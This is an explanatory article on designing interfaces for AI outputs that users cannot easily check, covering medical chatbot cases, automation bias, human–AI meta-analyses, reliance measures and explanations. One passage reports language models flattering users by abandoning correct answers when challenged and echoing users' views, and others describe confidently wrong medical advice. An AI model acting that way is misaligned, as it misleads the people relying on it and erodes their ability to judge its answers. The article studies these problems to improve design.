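# Designing interfaces for AI systems whose outputs users cannot easily check

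## Why some AI outputs are hard to check, and what people do with them

People now act on diagnoses, health advice, research summaries and draft documents that AI systems produce, and they let some of these systems operate a computer for them. Often they cannot easily tell whether the output is right. Interface designers must therefore choose what users see, what users have to do before accepting an output, and how mistakes are found afterwards. The subject draws on human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines and has long concentrated on aircraft and industrial plants. It also draws on newer experiments with large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

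Two conversations from a British trial of chatbots as medical advisers show how hard AI outputs can be to check. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave two participants the same fictional scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke caused by bleeding into the space around the brain. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reproduces what they typed. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time that has since been retired, suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant described the same stiff neck and trouble with light, but said that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised this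 participant to go to the emergency room.

The first participant had little reason to doubt the advice, which was calm and specific and would have suited a migraine. To see that it was wrong, the participant had to know that a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean bleeding, and people ask a chatbot because they don't know such things. The participant also didn't see the other reply, which would have shown how much the advice depended on a few words.

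### Four reasons an output resists checking

Sometimes users lack the expertise to check an AI's output. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) is about researchers who hand whole analyses to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. It notes that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. People can also believe an answer without being able to defend it. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants who consulted ChatGPT on one problem believed its answer was correct in 88.2% of cases and thought they could prove it in 71.4%. Both figures are self-reports from about twenty attempts, so the share who could have proved the answer may be lower than 71.4%.

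Users can also lack information that expertise would not supply. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision within days of a catheter procedure on his heart. He asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. The reply was that it was possible and usually temporary, with a suggestion to tell his doctor. When the physicians later rephrased the question as a present symptom and asked whether it could be a stroke, the reply included advice not to delay seeking care. The patient had seen only the first reply, so he could not tell that a different question could bring more urgent advice.

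Time is a separate obstacle, and it stops experts too. *Verification cost* is the time, effort and knowledge a user must spend to find out whether an output is right. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula. Let $C_w$ be the cost of doing the task oneself, $C_a$ the cost of having the AI do it, $C_v(s)$ the cost of checking to depth $s$, $p_a$ the chance that the output is right, and $\phi(s)$ the chance that a check of that depth catches an error. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand, so delegation with checking saves effort only when

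$$C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w < C_w.$$

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to delegate, the AI is right nine times in ten, and the check catches 80% of errors. Redoing the failures takes 4.8 minutes on average, which leaves about 50 minutes for the check before delegation stops saving time. That may not be enough, because a skim finds only the glaring errors, and recomputing the result, comparing it with outside sources and asking an expert each take more effort than the last. Two outputs in a hundred would still be wrong after this check, and the inequality leaves out the consequences of those errors because it counts only effort.

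A user who skips the check may therefore be taking a reasonable risk to save time. Designers can make checking more worthwhile by making it easier, which saves effort for every user who checks. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues similarly that the author of a scientific paper has to lay out an argument clearly only once, while every reader of a muddled paper has to reconstruct the argument again.

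Finally, users may find out that an output was wrong too late, or never. The man with double vision stayed at home for about 24 hours, until a third episode made him call an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a temporary interruption of the brain's blood supply, and he recovered. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports a still unproven allegation that the chatbot discouraged the plaintiff from seeking treatment before a life-threatening clot in the lung. Someone who takes bad advice and gets better anyway learns nothing from it, or learns the wrong thing. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the result "calibration debt": satisfactory everyday use raises people's reliance faster than the system's record warrants, and severe failures are too rare to bring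 it back down. They propose this as a concept and have not measured it, though it fits how people usually learn from feedback.

Different users face different combinations of obstacles. The clinician in the table uses *decision support*, software that recommends a judgment or action but leaves the final decision to a person.

| Obstacle | Patient asking a chatbot | Clinician with decision support | User of an agent |
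|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Usually missing | Usually present, thinner outside the clinician's own field | Varies; people often delegate what they cannot do themselves |
| Information | Feels the symptoms but may not know which ones matter | Can examine the patient, but may not see what the software drew on | Reads a summary of the steps, and may not see the files or websites they changed |
| Time | Secondary, since more time rarely supplies the missing knowledge | Often the main obstacle, when a full check means rereading the record | Grows with the length of the task |
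| Late or absent truth | Hours or days, sometimes never | Sometimes never, if the patient goes elsewhere | Often after the action has taken effect |

A link to a clinical guideline may help a clinician, who can find the relevant line quickly, but a patient may have to trust the guideline without being able to check it. Bean and colleagues note that even health professionals often struggle to assess AI recommendations and work them into their decisions.

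### Accepting, rejecting and missing

Whatever makes an output hard to check, the user either accepts it or doesn't, and either can be a mistake. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, call it *overreliance* when a user accepts an AI output that is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case, and researchers have several ways of measuring it.

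Judging reliance by outcome can seem harsh on users who decide sensibly. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person who has historically been right 60% of the time, and is now unsure, consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Taking the advice is sensible, but on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, the decision counts as overreliance under the outcome-based definition. Fok and Weld would also judge the user's strategy by whether the user could expect the AI to do better on that kind of task. The outcome-based definition is still more useful for counting the errors that get through, but it should not be used to judge the user.

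Good decisions of this kind depend on *calibration*, the match between the confidence a system states or a user feels and how often the output is right. If a system gives a hundred diagnoses with 80% confidence in each, about eighty should be correct. The same test applies to the user's confidence.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own correct judgment. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never do this and would have cut the power to idle instead. People evidently cannot predict how they will respond to an alert, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask users whether they check.

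The other kind is an error of omission, in which the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they had worked without it. The headache advice would have led to an error of commission, whereas a drafting tool that leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's letter invites an error of omission. Omissions are arguably harder to design against because nothing on the page looks doubtful. Aviation studies differ on which kind is more common. Two found more commission errors, while another found omission rates of 55% and no commission errors, so a designer cannot assume that guarding against one kind also guards against the other.

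People also sometimes rely on algorithms too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. People tend to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's, even when the algorithm errs less often. Yet in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. The stakes and the kind of task seem to matter, and people seem to resist algorithms more when a decision calls for moral or personal judgment. A warning that makes users more suspicious of all outputs is therefore not clearly an improvement, because it may prevent some overreliance but cause underreliance.

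### What human-factors research had already found

Much of this was known long before chatbots. In a short paper on automated industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate operators still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must still monitor the system, and take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong. People are bad at monitoring; in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also get worse at taking over, because they lose practice when they no longer do the work by hand.

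As AI systems improve and errors become rarer, the reviewer's job comes to resemble the one Bainbridge described, in which a person checks hours of correct output for an occasional mistake. Reviewers then become less careful, which human-factors researchers call "learned carelessness". Fewer errors may still get through overall, since there are fewer to catch, but human review probably contributes less and less to that result.

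In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse and disuse as two ways people go wrong with automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define misuse as failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse as failures that occur when people reject its capabilities. The terms correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. A doctor might keep the structure of an AI-drafted letter, correct one dose and leave the rest unchecked.

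Their main concern was trust, which they treat as an attitude: the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. *Trust Us* proposes a step in between, in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive and form an intention. Behaviour can diverge from attitude at either step. A patient who can't reach a doctor may act on a chatbot's advice despite distrusting it, and a clinician may trust a tool but not use it because it takes too long to load.

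Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for a full understanding to be practical. Nearly every user of a language model is in this position. The sensible design aim is therefore trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task, which will sometimes mean lowering users' trust.

### What fluent language models add

A language model's wrong answers are written as clearly as its right ones, and Passi and colleagues report that users often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, especially when checking would take a lot of work. One participant in the headache trial justified a decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". The man with double vision called the chatbot's reply valuable, precise and understandable, and the doctors' explanation partly incomprehensible. His specialist had also thought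 the symptoms harmless, but had told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if they came back. Saenger and colleagues add that he already suspected a stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation, which made the chatbot's answer easier to accept.

The easiest way to check an answer in a chat window is to ask again, but this is a poor check. The same question can produce a different answer. When users ask something like "Are you sure?", models have often apologised and abandoned a correct answer. In one example from Passi and colleagues, a model that had placed the Taj Mahal correctly could move it to Australia. Models have also tended to echo users' views. These findings come from models of 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. But two matching replies from the same model are still weak evidence, because both can rest on the same mistake.

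Many outputs also have no single right answer. Most experiments on reliance assume that somebody knows the correct answer and that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Neither assumption fits a treatment summary or a research plan. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) notes that chatbot replies often combined good and poor recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. Users then have to judge each part of an answer, which takes more knowledge than accepting or rejecting the whole.

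*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) ranks tasks by how far software can check the result automatically. A new algorithm with a suite of tests scores high, so an agent can keep trying until the tests pass. A standard report scores low, and a person must read it even if it is routine. Product strategy is worse because it is new and software cannot check it. When an output is wrong, even a perfect test does not show what the right one would be.

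People can also overrely on AI output that contains no errors. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements. Their writing shifted towards the model's first version, and the advertisements were less varied. No single advertisement was wrong, so counting accepted errors would not have revealed the overreliance.

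Mistakes that look right are more serious in agents than in chatbots. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a small misreading that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can lead an agent to modify data, change permissions or start an irreversible process. A user who waits for the agent's closing summary may be checking a description of actions it has already taken.

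## Deciding whether a human check will help, and measuring it

Most products that give AI advice leave the final decision to a person. This improves the result only if the person is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, and can recognize those cases. Designers should find out whether both conditions hold before they work on warnings or explanations. If either condition fails, it may be better to let the person or the AI decide alone, or to give each a separate part of the work.

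The second condition depends partly on how the AI fails. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If software tends to misread blurred X-rays, a radiologist can learn to recheck them. If its errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to always follow whichever is right more often, the AI or the user.

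### How combinations compare with people and AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured a person, an AI and the two together on the same task. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which researchers conventionally call a small effect. The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone.

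The right comparison depends on the alternatives. A company that could let software approve expense claims unattended should test whether adding staff review leads to better decisions than the software makes alone. A patient at home will decide what to do in any case, so the first test should be whether patients decide better with a chatbot than without one. The chatbot should still be scored on its own, because comparing its score with that of the patients who use it shows how much good advice goes unused.

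The result also depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
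|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another, simpler reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is better than the AI can match the better of the two by ignoring its advice, so any advice they use well is a gain. But a person who is worse than the AI has to accept most of its advice just to perform as well as it does.

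Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results could also be compared with the AI alone, and there the combination fell 0.35 short of the better performer. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, and peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the newest models. Still, the second analysis found the same pattern as the first in an almost entirely different set of studies, so the shortfall is probably not limited to older AI.

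Neither average is enough to decide a particular case, because results varied greatly between experiments, partly with the kind of task. In the 2024 analysis, combinations showed a loss on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain on tasks where they created something (+0.19), although the gain was based on 34 results and could have been due to chance. A designer of a diagnostic tool therefore has more reason to doubt that a human check will help than a designer of a drafting tool does.

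Dividing the work may help more than having a person review a complete answer. For instance, software could check a patient's whole medication list for interactions while the clinician asks which of the tablets the patient actually takes. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with the better of person or AI alone. Other features of those experiments could explain this, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

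### What people can learn from feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and gives a more hopeful reading. It records what participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants that feedback in any condition.

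Humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (0.12) and worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its advice. There, the estimate with feedback was 0.30, but it rested on only 24 results and its interval included zero. Without feedback it was −0.31, with an interval entirely below zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is.

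This is plausible, but none of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback. Tasks on which researchers can give prompt feedback may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the association stayed in the same direction. This makes the finding more robust, but it is still correlational.

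Many real users get no timely feedback either, but designers can sometimes change that. When a biopsy result arrives, a hospital could show it to the radiologist beside their own reading and the AI's, so that they gradually learn where each tends to fail. This only works for people who use a system repeatedly and whose cases eventually get a reliable answer, so it does little for a patient who asks a chatbot about one bad headache.

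### When the AI is much better than its user

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO far outscored physicians in a test on difficult cases. The system has a language model simulate a panel of clinicians who decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint that introduced the system, describes how Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters, in which a second language model holds the case file and reveals findings only on request. In the results that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the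 system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These scores compare the system with physicians but do not measure what physicians would do with its advice. Suppose that the physician's errors and the system's are independent. In 100 of the complex cases, both would be right in about 30, only the system in 53, only the physician in 6, and neither in 11. A physician who overruled the system in all six cases where only the physician was right would prevent six wrong diagnoses. But if the same physician also rejected more than six of the 53 diagnoses that only the system got right, about one in nine, the pair would do worse than the system alone. In 100 of the emergency cases, only the physician would be right in about 9 and only the system in about 42, so the pair would do worse if the physician rejected more than roughly one in five of those 42.

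The assumption of independence probably overstates how well the physician would do on cases the system gets wrong, because those cases are likely to be hard for people too. With a gap this wide, underreliance does more harm than overreliance, so an interface that makes physicians generally more suspicious would probably make results worse. People may also fail to recognize when they are in this position. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 participants, people who overestimated their own performance tended to underrely on the AI.

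Microsoft's results don't show that hospitals should remove the physician. Microsoft tested individual generalists, but difficult cases often go to specialists or teams, who would presumably score higher. EconoTimes also notes that simulated cases don't measure treatment or patient outcomes. A physician at the bedside may notice something that never enters the record, and a system that works from the record cannot correct for the omission. The physician may then help most by checking the system's inputs, such as whether the history is complete, and may add little by repeating the whole diagnosis. The calculation is worth redoing with the scores of the people who will use the product.

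### Measuring reliance case by case

Overall scores show whether a user and an AI work well together, but not why. Counting how often users agree with the AI is misleading, because users often agree with advice that matches what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask users for an answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. They calculate two shares, using only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right.

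*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switches to the advice:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user holds firm:

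$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. A score of 1 on both would mean that the user resolved every such disagreement correctly, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal because nobody can detect random errors. A user who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a user who always ignores it scores the reverse.

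In their own experiment, the measures picked up a change that a trust questionnaire would have missed. 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw plain advice, and others saw it with the influential words highlighted. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference that was only just statistically significant, while relative self-reliance stayed at around 70%. Final accuracy was 54% with plain advice and 56% with highlighting, too close to tell apart. Trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

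These scores still need careful interpretation, because the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. With only two possible answers, its advice was no better than guessing unless the user could tell when it was right. People who noticed how poor the advice was would have had good reason to ignore much of it, so a relative AI reliance of 30% is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

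Comparing scores between studies is harder still. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in different ways. Ten experiments used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten used the traditional approach, which counts every AI error the user accepts as overreliance, even if the user would have made the same error without the AI. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices as participants, so their scores are a weak guide to what clinicians or other experts will do.

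### Two interfaces with nearly the same accuracy

An invented example shows why designers need both measures. Suppose users and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a patient needs emergency care. Both are right in 55 cases, only the AI in 25, only the user in 15, and neither in 5. The AI alone scores 80 and the user alone 70. The designers try two interfaces on these cases, and users keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

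| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches, out of 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Correct holds, out of 15 | 6 | 12 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 9 | 3 |
| Right advice rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Final accuracy | 81 | 82 |

Final accuracy counts the 55 cases that the user and the AI both get right, plus those in which the user correctly switches to the AI's answer or correctly keeps their own. It is nearly the same for both interfaces. With Interface B, wrong advice displaces a right answer in 3 cases instead of 9, but users reject right advice in five more cases. The five cases that the user and the AI both get wrong stay wrong with either interface. The traditional count would add them to overreliance, giving 14 cases for Interface A and 8 for Interface B.

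The example also gives a general test of whether the human check is worth having. Let $n_H$ be the number of cases only the person gets right and $n_A$ the number only the AI gets right. The combination beats the AI alone when

$$n_H \times \text{relative self-reliance} > n_A \times (1-\text{relative AI reliance}).$$

The left side counts the AI errors users correct, and the right side counts the good advice they reject. Users correct 6 errors and reject 5 pieces of good advice with Interface A, and correct 12 and reject 10 with Interface B. Both interfaces pass, but net gains of one and two cases may not justify the time users spend checking.

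Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip to hospital. Suppose it is ten times as bad. Suppose also that the AI's wrong advice is too cautious, so accepting it means a wasted trip, and that the right advice people reject is to seek emergency care, so each rejection means a missed emergency. Interface A then causes 9 × 1 + 5 × 10 = 59 units of harm, and Interface B causes 3 × 1 + 10 × 10 = 103. Interface A is clearly better, despite its lower accuracy and greater overreliance.

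Now suppose the AI's wrong advice is too reassuring, and the right advice that people reject is that they can safely stay at home. The total harm is 9 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 95 for Interface A and 3 × 10 + 10 × 1 = 40 for Interface B, so B is now the better interface, although users behave as they did before. With these counts, Interface A is better only if rejecting right advice does more than 1.2 times as much harm as accepting wrong advice. A real system will err in both directions, so designers have to sort the cases by what happens to the patient before they can choose an interface.

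In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), researchers found this kind of trade-off when they varied the role an AI played in people's decisions. An AI that acted as a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and one that gave direct recommendations had the opposite effect. An AI that offered analysis without a recommendation reduced both, but only when it performed poorly. A report that an interface reduces overreliance is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the effect on underreliance.

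These numbers are unreliable when the test is small. The 95% interval for 12 correct holds out of 15 is about 55% to 93%, and for six out of 15 it is about 20% to 64%, so the two overlap even though one count is double the other. The problem grows as the AI improves, because cases in which only the person is right become rarer. In the calculation for MAI-DxO, 100 cases would include only about six such cases. Designers can collect more cases or insert known mistakes.

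Asking people for a first answer may also change how they use the advice. If the finished product won't ask for one, designers can have people answer the cases without AI in an earlier session and compare those answers with what the same people decide later with AI.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Schemmer's measures score each decision by its outcome. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this mixes up different failings and can lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose a third interface, used on the same 100 cases, produced 19 correct switches and 4 correct holds, for an accuracy of 78. Users would have scored 80 by always following the AI, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet they accepted wrong advice in 11 of the disagreements and rejected right advice in only 6, which suggests they relied on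 it too much. A designer could use the same data to argue for encouraging or discouraging trust.

Guo and colleagues separate how often people take the AI's advice from how well they choose when to take it. Their *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. They compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. *Reliance loss* is the accuracy a user loses by taking too much or too little advice. *Discrimination loss* is the accuracy lost by taking it in the wrong cases, which can happen even when the user takes a sensible amount.

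Interfaces A and B lose accuracy in different ways. A decision-maker with perfect hindsight would take the AI's answer in 25 of the 40 disagreements and score 95. Users of Interface A take it in 29. Even if they chose the best 29 cases, they would accept 4 wrong answers along with the 25 right ones and score 91. So 4 of the 14 points they lose come from taking too much advice and 10 from taking it in the wrong cases. Users of Interface B take the AI's answer in 18 disagreements and would score 88 if they chose the best 18. They lose 7 points by taking too little advice and 6 by taking it in the wrong cases.

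The designers of Interface B could start by telling users how often the AI is right, since users seem to underrate it. This would help Interface A less, because its users need help recognising which advice is bad. Guo and colleagues warn that a change aimed at one kind of loss usually affects the other too, so the split is a guide to what to try first.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way, and two of the results changed what the original findings seemed to mean. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with AI help, and explanations did not improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people took somewhat too much advice, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the lost performance came from accepting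 advice on the wrong questions. Lowering trust in the AI overall would therefore have been the wrong remedy, and Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that help people see where the AI is likely to fail.

In the other experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from having the human answers as well as the AI's. No interface could have made the combination much better than the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI complement each other. Designers can calculate this gain before they build anything, using a set of cases with known answers, the AI's answers and the answers of typical users working alone. If the gain is very small, a better review screen will not make the human check much more useful.

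The ideal score of 95 may be too high, because it can be reached only if something in each case reveals which answer is right, and users without hindsight may not have such a clue. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and estimate how well a decision-maker could do knowing only how the AI and the person usually perform in each group. If even the lower bound is well above the AI's own score, users probably have something to contribute.

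The framework also assumes that the user chooses either their own answer or the AI's. That suits a diagnosis or a decision about emergency care, but not a drafted letter, which a clinician can accept in part.

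## Giving users something they can check: explanations, sources and machine checks

Users who follow an AI's advice in the wrong cases need a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Designers usually offer an explanation or a list of sources, and for some outputs they can have software check the answer before anyone reads it. All of these can make answers easier to verify, but explanations and sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially when users notice them but don't examine them.

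### Explanations that only persuade

Researchers hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, because a user who sees bad reasons can reject the advice. In early experiments, people who got AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but they may not have improved by rejecting bad advice. The AI was usually much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores.

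In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88%, too close to 89% to tell the two apart. Adding explanations did not raise scores on the other two tasks either.

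The averages hardly moved because, on the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could spot most of its mistakes unaided. Explanations written by experts did not significantly improve the results, nor did a version that also gave the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. That version made people agree less often with the AI's doubtful answers, but they still had to find the right answer themselves.

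*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of why highlights can fail. An AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so a reader who checks only those will agree with the AI. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which was the original task. When Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' accounts of how they had used the explanations, 29 people mentioned reading faster and only 17 mentioned checking the AI's reasoning.

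Later work has mostly supported this. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They found that both very technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust.

Feeling that they understand an AI may make users more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers arranged for the AI's advice to be right half the time, and they showed about half the participants which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for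 the outcome. The researchers then tested how these ratings related to how often each person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent adopted more of its mistakes (a coefficient of +0.17). This is the sum of three coefficients. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer of its mistakes (−0.26). But people who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible, and both were associated with adopting more mistakes (+0.21 and +0.22, respectively).

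This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because the researchers randomized only who saw them. People who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly afterwards to justify doing so. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with adopting wrong advice (about 0.11), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment does show that designers should not assume from high transparency ratings that users are judging the advice well.

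### When checking is easier than doing the task

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about four times in five. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

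In the first experiment, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance on small mazes, which people could solve about as easily as they could check the route. It reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but found no clear effect.

The second experiment replaced the drawing with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to match each word to a square. Overreliance was higher than with the drawn route, and no lower than with no explanation. The researchers explain the earlier failures in the same way, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Some experiments had used tasks that were already easy, such as judging a film review. In others, following the explanation was as hard as doing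 the task. For example, people had to check an AI's summary of a passage by reading both the summary and an explanation of it.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. In another of the experiments, participants earned either one cent or fifty cents for each maze they got right, and they overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so catching and correcting every mistake was worth around twelve cents a maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower. If the AI had been wrong only once in a hundred mazes, the same diligence would have earned half a cent a maze even at the higher rate. As an AI improves, its users have less reason to check any one answer, and they will sensibly stop checking unless it takes less effort.

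The most dramatic result came from a drawing in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the people who saw this drawing accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them, each given about three wrong suggestions, and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory. The colour change also required software that could detect where the route broke the rules. A product with such software could reject the route and search again without involving the user.

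Fok and Weld conclude from these and other experiments that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where it did, people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence was enough without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were known, and five successes are not many.

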